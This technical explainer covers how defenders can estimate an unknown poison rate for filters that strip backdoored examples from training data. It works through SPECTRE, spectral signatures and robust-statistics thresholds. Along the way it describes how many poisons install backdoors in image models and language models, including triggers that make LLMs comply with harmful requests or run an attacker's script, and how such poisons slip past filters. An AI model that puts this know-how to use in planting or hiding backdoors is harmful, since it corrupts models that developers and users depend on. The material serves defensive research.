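# Estimating an unknown poison rate for filters that remove poisoned training data

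## The poison rate and the filters that ask for it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. Developers gather this data from many outside sources and cannot inspect all of it, so a person who controls one source can plant examples. In a backdoor attack, the planted examples teach the model to associate a hidden trigger with an answer the attacker chose. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary accuracy tests do not expose the attack. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) illustrates this with a spam filter. An attacker adds an inconspicuous mark, such as a special character, to typical spam, labels the messages "not spam" and slips them into the training set. The resulting filter still catches everyday spam but lets through most messages that carry the mark.

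One family of defences cleans the training set using filters from robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data. These filters discard training examples whose internal representations in a trained network look abnormal. Most of them take as input the poison rate, which is the fraction of examples that the attacker controls. Defenders do not know this rate, so they supply a guess, called the assumed rate, and the filter's behaviour depends on it.

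### A backdoor made of 250 images

CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs, has ten classes with 5,000 training images each. An attacker can plant a backdoor by taking 250 pictures of trucks, setting one pixel at a fixed position to a fixed colour, labelling the pictures "deer" and adding them to the training set. "Deer" is then the target class, the label the attacker wants the network to give images carrying the pixel. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) trained a network on data of this kind. It classified 92% of clean test images correctly, about as many as a network trained on clean data. Its attack success rate, the share of test images carrying the pixel that it assigned to the target class, was 89%. They followed the set-up of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018), which reported a rate close to 90% with the same number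 of poisons.

The attacker in both papers sees the training data and knows the network's design and training method, but the user trains the network. A person who looked at the 250 images would notice trucks among the deer. Clean-label attacks avoid this weakness by altering images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels unchanged. Both kinds of attack put the poison under one label, which is why the filters work class by class.

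### How the filters work

The defender first trains a network on the whole untrusted dataset, including any backdoored examples, then runs every training example through it and records the activations of a late hidden layer. These activations form a vector called the example's representation, which is 4,096 numbers long in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Hayase and colleagues. Within each class, the filter gives every example an outlier score for how abnormal its representation is and discards the examples with the highest scores. The defender then trains a new network on the remaining examples.

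The first network has to be trained on the poisoned data before the filter can clean it. When Tran and colleagues applied their filter directly to the images, the signal was too weak to detect. Training amplifies whatever predicts the label, and the trigger predicts it very well, so the later layers separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones. Manoj and Blum also gave theoretical support for filtering by proving that, under certain assumptions, learning a classifier that resists backdoors and identifying the corrupted training examples are nearly equivalent problems.

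The filter's removal fraction, the share of examples it discards, need not equal the assumed poison rate. Tran and colleagues discard 1.5 times as many examples as they assume to be poisoned, so the filter can still catch every poison if some clean examples rank above some poisons. With 250 poisons and 5,000 clean deer images, the filter removes 375 examples. If every poison ranks above every clean image, its poison recall (the share of poisons it removes) is 100%, and its clean false positive rate (the share of clean examples it removes) is 125 out of 5,000, or 2.5%.

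Tran and colleagues' filter detects what they call a spectral signature, the trace that poisoned examples leave in the covariance of a class's representations. If the poisoned and clean images have different average representations, the class is stretched along the line between the two averages. The filter subtracts the class mean from every representation, finds the direction in which the class varies most (the top singular vector of the centred data) and scores each example by its squared projection on that direction. When Tran and colleagues added triggered airplanes to the "bird" class, the length of the mean representation rose only from 78.75 to 78.86, but the largest singular value rose from 1,194 to 1,613. In their main experiments, with 250 or 500 poisons, one round of removal left at most 57 poisons. Retraining then brought the attack success rate to within one percentage point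 of the rate at which a cleanly trained network makes the same error.

The direction of greatest variance may not separate the poisons from the clean deer images, because the clean images also differ among themselves. When Hayase and colleagues ran the 2018 filter against 250 one-pixel poisons, it removed only 103, and the attack still succeeded 88% of the time on the retrained network. The result depends heavily on which two classes the attacker picks. Across nine other pairs, with 500 one-pixel poisons, the same filter removed between 195 and 491.

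SPECTRE, the filter that Hayase and colleagues propose, first tries to remove the effect of the clean data's natural variation. It projects the representations onto a smaller number of leading directions, because 5,000 examples are too few for a reliable robust estimate of covariance in 4,096 dimensions. A robust estimator, which also takes the assumed poison rate as an input, then approximates the mean and covariance of the clean examples alone. The filter uses these estimates to whiten the data, rescaling the representations so that clean data has equal variance in every direction. After whitening, excess variance in any direction suggests poisoned examples.

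The last step is to compute the quantum entropy score. For a whitened representation h, the score is hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1)), Σ is the covariance of all the whitened data, and I is the identity matrix. The parameter α sets how strongly the score favours the directions with the most excess variance. At α = 0 every direction counts equally, and the score is the squared length of h, up to a constant. As α grows without limit, only the top direction counts, as in the 2018 filter. Both extremes can fail. With 500 one-pixel poisons, which spread over many directions, scoring by the top direction alone left 118 in the data, while an intermediate value, α = 4, left none. With 62 poisons split among three trigger pixels, scoring by length left 22, while α = 4 left 5. On the attack with 250 one-pixel poisons, SPECTRE removed 249, and the attack success rate after retraining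 fell to 0.1%.

These methods are still in use. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) builds a detector for medical images on the 2018 version of spectral signatures because that version remains a common reference defence. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same method to code models. *GradSentry* (2026), which filters poisoned examples from fine-tuning data for large language models, lists both spectral signatures and SPECTRE as predecessors, though it scores gradients instead of activations.

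### Adding points and deleting them

Robust statistics describes the attacker through a contamination model. In the Huber model, each data point is drawn from the mixture (1 − ε)X + εN, where X is the clean distribution, N is an arbitrary distribution that the adversary chooses, and ε is the probability that a point comes from N. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, point out that this adversary can only add outliers and must choose them without seeing the clean sample.

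The strong contamination model removes both limits. The adversary inspects n clean points and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. Kamath (2024) notes in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* that this adversary can respond to the particular sample drawn.

An adversary who deletes points can erase everything a sample would have revealed about the mean. Diakonikolas and Kane give the example of a distribution in which only one value, the mean, has positive probability, equal to ε. The mean is easy to find in clean data because it is the only value that repeats, but an adversary who may delete an ε fraction of the sample can remove every copy.

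Adding 250 truck images to the deer class deletes no clean deer images, so that attack is close to Huber's model, except that the attacker has seen the data. Other attacks do delete clean data. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) replaces clean images in the target class with poisoned ones, which keeps the class at its original size and removes one possible clue to the attack. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) replaced recordings in the target class with versions whose events they had shifted in time. The stronger model is the safer description of attacks like these.

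### One attack, several rates

In both models, ε is a share of the data that the filter receives. Papers on backdoors often divide the number of poisons by something else. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, define two ratios, poisons as a share of the whole training set and as a share of a single class. Hayase and colleagues divide by the number of clean examples in the target class. *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023) divides by the size of the clean training set. For 250 poisons added to CIFAR-10, these definitions give the following figures.

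| The 250 poisons divided by | Calculation | Poison rate | Defined this way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean examples of the target class | 250 / 5,000 | 5% | Hayase and colleagues |
| all examples under the target label | 250 / 5,250 | 4.8% | Guo and colleagues, class ratio |
| clean examples in the dataset | 250 / 50,000 | 0.5% | *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* |
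| all examples in the dataset | 250 / 50,250 | 0.5% | Guo and colleagues, dataset ratio |

The difference between 5% and 4.8% is harmless, because a ratio r of poisons to clean examples corresponds to a class share of r/(1 + r), which stays close to r while r is small. Confusing a rate for the whole dataset with a rate for one class is dangerous. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) lists 250 poisons in CIFAR-10 as a rate of 0.5%, where Tran and colleagues write 5%. A defender who enters that 0.5% in a per-class filter understates the rate tenfold. The filter then removes one and a half times 0.5% of 5,000 images, or about 38, so at least 212 of the 250 poisons stay in the training set however well the filter ranks them.

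Notation does little to prevent this mistake. Tran and colleagues use ε for the mixing weight of two distributions in their theory, for a number of examples in their algorithm, and for a percentage of added images in their results.

Tamang converts the poison rate for the whole dataset to the rate within the target class with the formula p/(q + p), where p is the fraction of the dataset that is poisoned and q is the fraction made up of clean target-class examples. For the CIFAR-10 example, this is 0.005/0.105, or 4.8%. The rate within the target class depends heavily on the size of that class. In a dataset with 100 equal classes, poisons making up the same 0.5% of the dataset would be a third of the target class.

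Tamang's own experiments show how misleading a dataset rate can be. Poisoning 10% of a chest X-ray dataset, where the target class held about a quarter of the images, produced a class rate of 28%. On CIFAR-10, dataset rates of 1%, 5% and 10% produced class rates of 9%, 33% and 50%. Across those three rates, the probability that the spectral score ranked a random poison above a random clean image fell from 0.93 to 0.81 to 0.55, barely better than chance. At the highest rate, the backdoor worked 97% of the time.

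Tamang does not explain this failure of the spectral score, which is probably due to the position of the class mean. The score measures distance from that mean, and when the two groups are equal in size, the mean lies halfway between them, so neither group looks more abnormal. The strong contamination model excludes this case by requiring ε to be below one half. A reader who saw only "10% poisoning" would have no reason to suspect that the groups were equal in size.

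Subsampling also changes the poison rate. Riaño and colleagues poisoned 592 of the 5,923 recordings in a target class, or 10%. To test the filters, they kept all 592 but capped the clean recordings at 3,000, which raised the pool's poison rate to 16.5%. They rightly used the higher rate to set the number of removals. At 10%, the same rule would have removed only 539 recordings, fewer than the 592 that were poisoned.

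### What the defender has to find out

Experimenters know the poison rate because they planted the poison. Hayase and colleagues used the true number of poisons to set the number of removals in every test. Tamang assumes a defender who has full access to the model and the training data but does not know the trigger, the target class or the poison rate. One of the paper's measures is recall when the filter flags exactly as many examples as the attacker poisoned, and Tamang cautions that no real defender knows that number. A defender also cannot assume that a dangerous attack must have a noticeable rate. In the setting that Manoj and Blum analyse, a backdoor can succeed by poisoning a vanishingly small fraction of the data, provided the number of poisons is large enough.

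If a defender doesn't know the target class, filtering can also remove many clean examples from the other classes. The algorithm of Tran and colleagues removes the same number of examples from every class, so on CIFAR-10 an allowance for 250 poisons leads it to remove 3,750 examples, at least 3,500 of them clean. SPECTRE instead filters only the class with the highest average quantum entropy score, which was the right class in every experiment where the attack success rate exceeded 33%. But some class has the highest score even in an unpoisoned dataset. A defender therefore needs to know whether a class contains any poison, and how much, before choosing an assumed rate.

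## Where the rate enters a filter's settings

The 2018 spectral-signature filter uses the assumed rate only to set how many examples to discard. SPECTRE uses it at every stage: to choose the class to filter, to estimate what the clean data in that class look like, and to set how many examples to remove. Most papers write ε for both the true poison rate and the defender's guess, which makes the two easy to confuse. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) uses η for the true share of corrupted data and τ for the share that the algorithm expects.

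A filter can use the assumed rate τ in a hard or a soft way. A hard use fixes or caps the number of examples the filter removes, regardless of the data. A soft use sets only how much irregularity the filter tolerates, and the data then determine how many examples it removes. When τ sets the removal count, doubling τ doubles the number of examples removed, but doubling a tolerance may change nothing or may determine whether the filter ever stops.

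### Removal counts

Both filters discard 1.5 times the assumed number of poisons. Tran and colleagues' filter takes that number directly, as an upper bound, while SPECTRE takes a fraction τ and removes 1.5τn examples. In Hayase and colleagues' pseudocode, n counts all the examples of the class, but in an appendix it counts only the clean ones. With 250 poisons among 5,250 images and τ = 5%, SPECTRE would remove 394 images under the first definition and 375 under the second.

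The factor of 1.5 is a rule of thumb, but the theory of Tran and colleagues shows how large an allowance a filter may need. They call clean and poisoned data ε-spectrally separable if some cut-off along the direction of greatest variance has fewer than an ε fraction of the clean points beyond it and fewer than an ε fraction of the poisons short of it. The clean points beyond the cut-off can then be almost as numerous as the poisons, so a filter may have to discard nearly 2ε of the class to remove everything beyond it. A filter that discards 1.5ε catches every poison only if the clean examples that rank above the lowest-ranked poison are at most half as numerous as the poisons.

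Whether the data are separable depends on the true poison rate, so a defender cannot make them separable by entering a different rate in the filter's settings. Tran and colleagues prove that clean and poisoned data are separable when the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poison rate and σ² bounds the variance of both groups in every direction. To meet this condition, the means must be about 7.7σ apart when poisons make up 10% of a class, and about 24.5σ apart when they make up 1%.

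Some simpler estimators of the mean also treat τ as a quota. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean, one of the methods Anderson and Phillips compare, sorts the values of each coordinate and discards the τn smallest and the τn largest, even when the data are clean.

### Stopping tests and cut-offs

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, developed the filters that SPECTRE uses to estimate the clean mean and covariance. Their mean filter assumes that clean data have variance 1 in every direction. It repeats three steps:

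1. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining examples. The covariance's top eigenvalue is the variance in the direction where the examples vary most.
2. If the top eigenvalue is below a threshold, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, project the examples onto that direction, discard those beyond a cut-off and return to step 1.

The theory gives the threshold only up to a constant, as 1 + O(τ log(1/τ)). According to Anderson and Phillips, the published code uses 1 + 3τ log(1/τ), with natural logarithms. The τ log(1/τ) term comes from the tails of the Gaussian distribution. In any direction, the most extreme τ fraction of clean points have squared deviations of order log(1/τ). An adversary who deletes them changes the variance by an amount of order τ log(1/τ), so the filter must tolerate a discrepancy of that size.

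Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that when the eigenvalue passes the test, the mean of the remaining data is within order τ√log(1/τ) of the true mean. The guarantee covers only the mean, so poisons may still remain. Suppose that 1% of a class is poison lying three standard deviations from the clean mean. The poison raises the variance in that direction by about 0.09, which is within the tolerance for τ = 1%, and moves the mean by only 0.03. That error is negligible when estimating a mean, but a backdoor defender still has 50 poisons in a class of 5,000. SPECTRE therefore takes only the estimates from these filters and scores every example in the class, including those the filters discarded.

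For the cut-off in step 3, the filter looks for a distance T such that too many examples lie farther than T + δ from the mean. The largest share it accepts is

8 exp(−T²/2ν) + 8τ / (T² log(d log(d/(τβ)))).

In this formula, d is the number of dimensions, ν describes how slowly the tails of the clean data fall off, and β is the failure probability the defender accepts. The slack δ = 3√(τ(λ − 1)), where λ is the top eigenvalue, allows for poisons having shifted the mean towards themselves. For λ = 1.6, the slack is 0.23 standard deviations at an assumed rate of 1% and 0.52 at 5%. The version that Anderson and Phillips test measures distances from the median and uses a slack of 2τ. With that slack, raising the assumed rate from 1% to 10% moves the cut-off by only about 0.18 standard deviations.

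The covariance filter works the same way, but with quadratic functions of the data. It whitens the examples with the current covariance estimate and finds the quadratic whose variance is largest relative to the value expected under a Gaussian. It stops when that variance is at most 1 + Cτ log²(1/τ) times the Gaussian value. Diakonikolas and colleagues say only that C is a sufficiently large constant, so a defender has to choose its value. The threshold peaks at τ ≈ 13.5% and shrinks at larger rates, so the formula is sensible only when τ is small.

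The covariance filter's cut-off is at least 10 log(1/τ) from the median, measured in standard deviations of the chosen quadratic. For a cut-off at distance T, the version in SPECTRE tolerates a share of 3τ/(T² log² T) of the examples beyond it. This comes to less than one example in a class of 5,000, so a single example that far out is enough to trigger a removal. Lowering the assumed rate makes the stopping test stricter but moves the cut-off outwards. The filter can then find too much variance but no example extreme enough to remove. Diakonikolas and colleagues' analysis rules out this deadlock only for large samples.

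SPECTRE also changes the poison rate without adjusting τ. The covariance filter needs data with mean zero, so SPECTRE pairs up the examples and subtracts one from the other. A difference is contaminated if either example in the pair is a poison. If 250 of 5,250 examples (about 4.8%) are poisons and the pairing is random, about 9.3% of the differences are contaminated. The pseudocode still passes the original rate to the covariance filter.

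Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a naive implementation of the theoretical settings often removed no outliers. They therefore adjust a constant in the tail bound by binary search until the filter discards between τ/2 and 3τ/2 of the data, or until the search has run too long. This heuristic, which they call adaptive tail bounding, turns a soft use of τ into a hard one. Once the filter starts pruning a class of 5,250 examples at τ = 5%, the search's target is 131 to 394 removals, even if the class contains ten poisons.

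The same paper contains a mean filter that does not take τ as an input. It assumes only that the clean variance is at most 1 in every direction, and it stops when the top eigenvalue is 9 or less. Otherwise it multiplies the largest deviation in the data by a random number between 0 and 1, weighted towards 1, and discards every example whose deviation is at least that large. On average this removes more poisons than clean examples, but the error in the mean is larger, of order √ε instead of ε√log(1/ε). At a poison rate of 5%, ignoring constants, the error is 0.22 instead of 0.09.

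### Shares per round and weight caps

Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) introduced the quantum entropy score in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. A filter uses the poison rate when deciding what to prune, not when computing the scores. Following the original code, Anderson and Phillips discard the highest-scoring τ/2 of the examples in each round, and they stop with the same eigenvalue test as the mean filter. The assumed rate sets the fraction removed in each round, but the number of rounds depends on the data, so this use of the rate is soft overall.

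*High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation via Gradient Descent* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020) assigns weights to examples instead of deleting them. Each step lowers the weights of the examples that contribute most to the variance in the direction where it is largest, then adjusts all the weights so that they are non-negative and sum to 1. In the implementation that Anderson and Phillips describe, no weight may exceed 1/((1 − 2τ)n). At least (1 − 2τ)n examples must therefore keep some weight, so the method can eliminate at most 2τn. This is a hard limit, but unlike a quota it does not force the method to eliminate any examples.

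The following table gives the values of these settings for a class of 5,000 examples.

| Setting | Formula | τ = 1% | τ = 5% | τ = 10% | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE's removal count | 1.5τn | 75 | 375 | 750 | hard |
| Mean filter's stopping threshold | 1 + 3τ log(1/τ) | 1.14 | 1.45 | 1.69 | soft |
| Covariance filter's stopping ratio, if C = 1 | 1 + Cτ log²(1/τ) | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.53 | soft |
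| Covariance filter's nearest cut-off | 10 log(1/τ) | 46 | 30 | 23 | soft |
| Removals under adaptive tail bounding | τn/2 to 3τn/2 | 25–75 | 125–375 | 250–750 | hard |
| Quantum entropy filter's removals per round | τn/2 | 25 | 125 | 250 | soft |
| Weight cap in gradient descent | 1/((1 − 2τ)n) | 1.02/n | 1.11/n | 1.25/n | hard |

### When the sample is too small

The rate-dependent tolerances apply only when there is enough data to make sampling noise negligible. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the guarantees of Diakonikolas and colleagues require d/τ² examples to estimate a mean and d²/τ² to estimate a covariance, where d is the dimension and τ is the assumed poison rate. For the 4,096-dimensional CIFAR-10 representations and τ = 5%, d²/τ² is about 6.7 billion, but each class has only 5,000 clean examples. Even after SPECTRE's projection, estimating the covariance requires 4 million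 examples in 100 dimensions and 160,000 in 20 dimensions. Lowering the assumed rate to 1% multiplies each of these requirements by 25, because checking a finer tolerance takes more data. These guarantees therefore don't explain SPECTRE's good empirical results on CIFAR-10.

A filter can fail on clean data if there are too few examples. Suppose there are 5,000 clean examples in 100 dimensions, with a true variance of 1 in every direction. By chance, the sample varies more in some directions than in others, and the top eigenvalue of its covariance is near (1 + √(d/n))² = (1 + √0.02)², or about 1.30. A filter that assumes a poison rate of 5% or 10% accepts these data, since its threshold is 1.45 or 1.69. A filter that assumes 1% has a threshold of 1.14, so it starts to prune. Pruning extreme examples lowers the variance a little, but it also shrinks the sample, which increases the noise. In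 a random sample of 2,500, the top eigenvalue would be about 1.44. The filter therefore keeps discarding clean data without reaching its threshold. In this example, any assumed rate below about 2.8% causes the problem.

This failure can occur even when the rate is correct. Anderson and Phillips ran the filters on 500 examples in 500 dimensions, with 10% of the examples corrupted and τ set to exactly 10%. In such data, sampling noise alone raises the top eigenvalue to about 4, far above the threshold of 1.69. The average of all the examples was 2.47 from the true mean, while the eigenvalue filter's estimate was 13.5 away and the quantum entropy filter's was 20.8 away. A single clean example is typically √500, or about 22, from the true mean, so the quantum entropy filter did little better than picking one clean example. Anderson and Phillips report that both filters kept removing examples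 until very few remained.

Their correction replaces the threshold with (1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)². The term √(d/n) accounts for the expected noise, and t/√n allows for chance variation around it. For t ≥ 5, n ≥ 16 and d ≤ 16n, they prove that clean Gaussian data stay below this threshold with probability at least 1 − 3 exp(−t²/8). They use t = 10. With the new threshold, the two filters' errors fell to 1.07 and 1.04. Dong and colleagues' error bound already had a √(d/n) term, but the stopping test in the code did not.

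The corrected threshold does not contain the rate τ, although τ still affects the cut-off and the share pruned per round. For 5,000 examples in 100 dimensions, the threshold is 1.65, about what the old formula gives at an assumed rate of 9%. The filter no longer prunes clean data, but it is less sensitive to poisons. A tight cluster of poisons making up 1% of the class would have to lie about eight standard deviations from the clean mean to raise the top eigenvalue to 1.65.

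The correction still assumes that clean data has the same variance in every direction, which is not true of a neural network's representations. Anderson and Phillips tested this with language models' representations of the word "field", taken from 400 sentences in which it means farmland. They rescaled the data to an average variance of 1. Even with the corrected threshold, the quantum entropy filter did significantly worse than the plain average unless they stopped it once it had removed more than 2τ of the data. This stopping rule again uses the assumed rate to set a hard cap on removals.

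### SPECTRE's choice of dimension and class

SPECTRE also needs the assumed rate to choose k, the number of dimensions it keeps. If k is too small, the projection can lose the direction that separates the poisons from the clean data. If k is too large, it includes directions in which the clean data are heavy-tailed, and the robust covariance estimate fails. No single value suits every attack. Hayase and colleagues found that one attack with 500 clean-label poisons required k to be at most 55, while a two-pixel attack with 31 poisons required at least 85. In the worst case for each setting, SPECTRE removed none of the poisons with k fixed at 20 and 4% with k fixed at 100.

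SPECTRE tries every k up to a maximum. For each one, it estimates the clean covariance using τ and removes 1.5τn examples. It then whitens the whole class with the covariance of the remaining examples and computes the average quantum entropy score. If the trial removed the poisons, they don't affect that covariance, so they stand out strongly after whitening and raise the average. SPECTRE keeps the k with the highest average. In the experiments, which supplied the true rate, this search removed at least 87% of the poisons in every case.

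SPECTRE finds the target class by repeating this search in every class and comparing the results. The defender therefore has to supply τ before knowing which class is poisoned, and the same τ applies to every class. If τ is too low, the trial removal leaves poisons in the target class. They inflate the covariance used for whitening, which lowers the score that should reveal them. If τ is too high, the trial removal takes extreme clean examples out of every class, which shrinks the estimated covariances and raises the scores of the clean classes as well.

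## How many poisons matter and how many could be there

A defender can narrow the plausible range of the poison rate before computing any outlier scores. The lower end is the smallest number of poisons an attack needs to work, and a filter can safely leave fewer than that in the data. The upper end is the largest number of examples an attacker could have inserted, which depends on where the data came from. Dividing these counts by the size of a class gives the rates that a per-class filter needs.

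### The smallest number that works

Hayase and colleagues trained undefended networks on CIFAR-10 data with 15 to 500 poisons in the deer class. The table shows the attack success rate for four of their attacks. The three-pixel attack splits the poisons into three groups, marks each group with a different pixel, and sets all three pixels on the test images. The periodic attack adds a repeating wave pattern to the whole image. The clean-label attack makes real deer images hard to classify and puts a small black-and-white patch in each corner.

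| Poisons | One pixel | Three pixels | Periodic | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 99% | 98% | 88% |
| 250 | 89% | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| 125 | 63% | 62% | 91% | 84% |
| 62 | 33% | 1% | 74% | 86% |
| 31 | 8% | 0.1% | 32% | 5% |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.3% | 2% |

The number of poisons a filter can safely leave behind depends on the attack. With 62 poisons, about 1.2% of the class, the three-pixel attack fails but the clean-label attack works 86% of the time. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to plan for the attack that needs the fewest poisons. Of the counts in the table, only 15 is low enough that all four attacks fail. SPECTRE removed none of the poisons when there were 15, and this did no harm.

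Even 15 may be too high, because trucks and deer are a hard pair for the attacker. When Hayase and colleagues tried nine other pairs of classes, 125 one-pixel poisons gave a success rate above 90% in seven of them, compared with 63% for trucks and deer. They did not report results with fewer poisons for those pairs.

An attacker can also make each poison stronger. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built weak and strong versions of five attacks on models that combine images and text, with the same poison rate for both. The weak versions succeeded 8% to 10% of the time and the strong ones 70% to 100%. A threshold measured on known attacks is therefore an estimate, and a stronger attack may need fewer poisons.

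### The poisons a filter leaves behind

The poisons left after filtering may be weaker or stronger than a fresh batch of the same size. In one three-pixel attack between the frog and bird classes, SPECTRE removed 300 of 500 poisons. After retraining with the remaining 200, the attack succeeded only 5% of the time, whereas 125 fresh poisons had given a 21% success rate without a defence. The filter had probably removed the poisons that affected the network most.

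Li and colleagues found the opposite with ToxicTextCLIP, an attack that poisons the captions used to train CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their filter, TraceGuard, sets its own removal fraction and detected 91.3% of the poisons. They then retrained the model without the detected poisons, using the true poison labels to keep every clean example. The attack still succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 81% when nothing was removed and 1.6% when all the poisons were removed. The published recall figures are consistent with a total of 900 poisons. If that is the total, the roughly 78 poisons left in a dataset of about 100,000 pairs were enough to keep the attack working.

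Each figure comes from a single training run, and another undefended run of the same attack reached 93%. The difference between 79% and 81% therefore means little, but chance is very unlikely to explain the drop to 1.6%.

The same control gave a very different result for TokenSwap, an attack on image captioning. TraceGuard detected 92.1% of those poisons, and removing only the detected ones cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 6.5%. Poison recall was nearly equal for the two attacks, but the removal was effective only against TokenSwap, so a recall target that works for one attack may fail for another.

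Deleting clean examples may also help the surviving poisons. When the 2018 spectral-signature filter was applied to data with 62 one-pixel poisons, it removed 93 clean deer images and no poisons, and the attack's success rate rose from 33% to 52%. With ToxicTextCLIP, the success rate was 79% when only the poisons TraceGuard detected were removed, and 92% when the clean examples it wrongly flagged were removed too. Variation between training runs could account for part of both differences, but a threshold measured on the full class may not hold after filtering.

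### Near-constant counts in language models

Researchers used to describe attacks on language-model pretraining by the share of the training data an attacker controls, often 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share or the number of poisoned documents determines success. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data and used three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

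Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured the perplexity of the model's output, or how unpredictable the text was, with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, with increases above 200, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

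The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, which gives a poison rate for the whole dataset of

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%.

For the 600-million-parameter model, trained on 12 billion tokens, the poison rate was 0.0035%. When the number of poisons stays constant, doubling the dataset halves the rate. If 250 documents were also enough in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the rate would be 0.0000028%.

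A fixed assumed rate therefore becomes more wasteful as datasets grow. In the 260-billion-token corpus, an assumed rate of 0.1% allows for about 155,000 poisoned documents of this length, roughly 620 times the number the attack needs. A filter that removed 1.5 times the assumed amount would discard 390 million tokens to catch 420,000 poisoned ones.

Poisons this rare are also harder to find. With 250 poisons in the deer class, Tran and colleagues' condition guarantees spectral separation if the clean and poisoned means are at least about 11 standard deviations apart. At a poison rate of 0.00016%, the guarantee requires about 1,900 standard deviations. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a filter might still succeed at a smaller distance.

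### How far the constant count extends

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on examples of the behaviour they want. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisons largely determined the attack's success rate, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

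The number of poisons needed to install a backdoor differs greatly between attacks. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisons for a backdoor that makes models answer "Sure", across fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B with a backdoor that triggers hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisons reached a 90% success rate, and 750 poisons were too few to install the backdoor reliably even when they made up 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisons.

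Complex behaviour may also need more poison in pretraining. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the gibberish result does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder behaviour, in which a command-line agent downloads and runs an attacker's script. They pretrained a model on a poisoned corpus of 100 billion tokens, then post-trained it on clean data. They counted an attack on a prompt as successful if any of 32 attempts produced the malicious command.

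Hu and colleagues attacked their 4-billion-parameter model using a rare string as the trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents, 0.0005% of the corpus, the attack succeeded on only 1.4% of prompts, so ten times the 250 documents achieved little. It succeeded on 0.8% of prompts when poisoned documents made up 0.01% of the corpus, and on 20% when they made up 0.1%. These were single runs, and Hu and colleagues attribute the lower result at 0.01% to noise. A more natural trigger, a file path containing a company's name, worked on 93% of prompts at the 0.1% poison rate. The experiment does not show whether the required number of poisoned documents stays constant as datasets grow, because the corpus size was fixed.

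*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) is a more direct challenge to counting poisons alone. Its backdoor makes Qwen3-8B answer in German when a prompt begins with the name Michael. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone produced no German answers, but adding clean examples made the backdoor work. In a training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the backdoor's success rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were. The clean examples apparently help the model learn that only the trigger should produce the behaviour. A defender who estimates the lower end by training on poisons alone could therefore mistake a dangerous attack for a harmless one.

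### How many poisons an attacker could insert

Records of where the data came from can give an upper bound on the number of poisons. If the defender believes that an attacker controls at most k sources, the bound for a class is the combined size of the k largest contributions to that class. The defender has to calculate this bound for each class, because an attacker can give every poison the same label.

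The bound depends on how the defender defines a source. If the limit is 20 examples per account, one person with 50 accounts can contribute 1,000. Accounts, domains or suppliers that a single attacker could control should therefore count as one source.

Where anyone can buy control of a source, the attacker's budget limits how many poisons there could be. Many large image datasets consist of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. A person who buys an expired domain can therefore replace the images it once hosted. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) ranked expired domains by images per dollar and found that $1,000 would buy control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. Control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images, would cost $60.

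This attacker can change the images but not their captions or labels, so in a labelled dataset, only purchased images that already carry the target label count towards the bound for that class. The attack fails against users who check each image against a published cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues alerted their maintainers.

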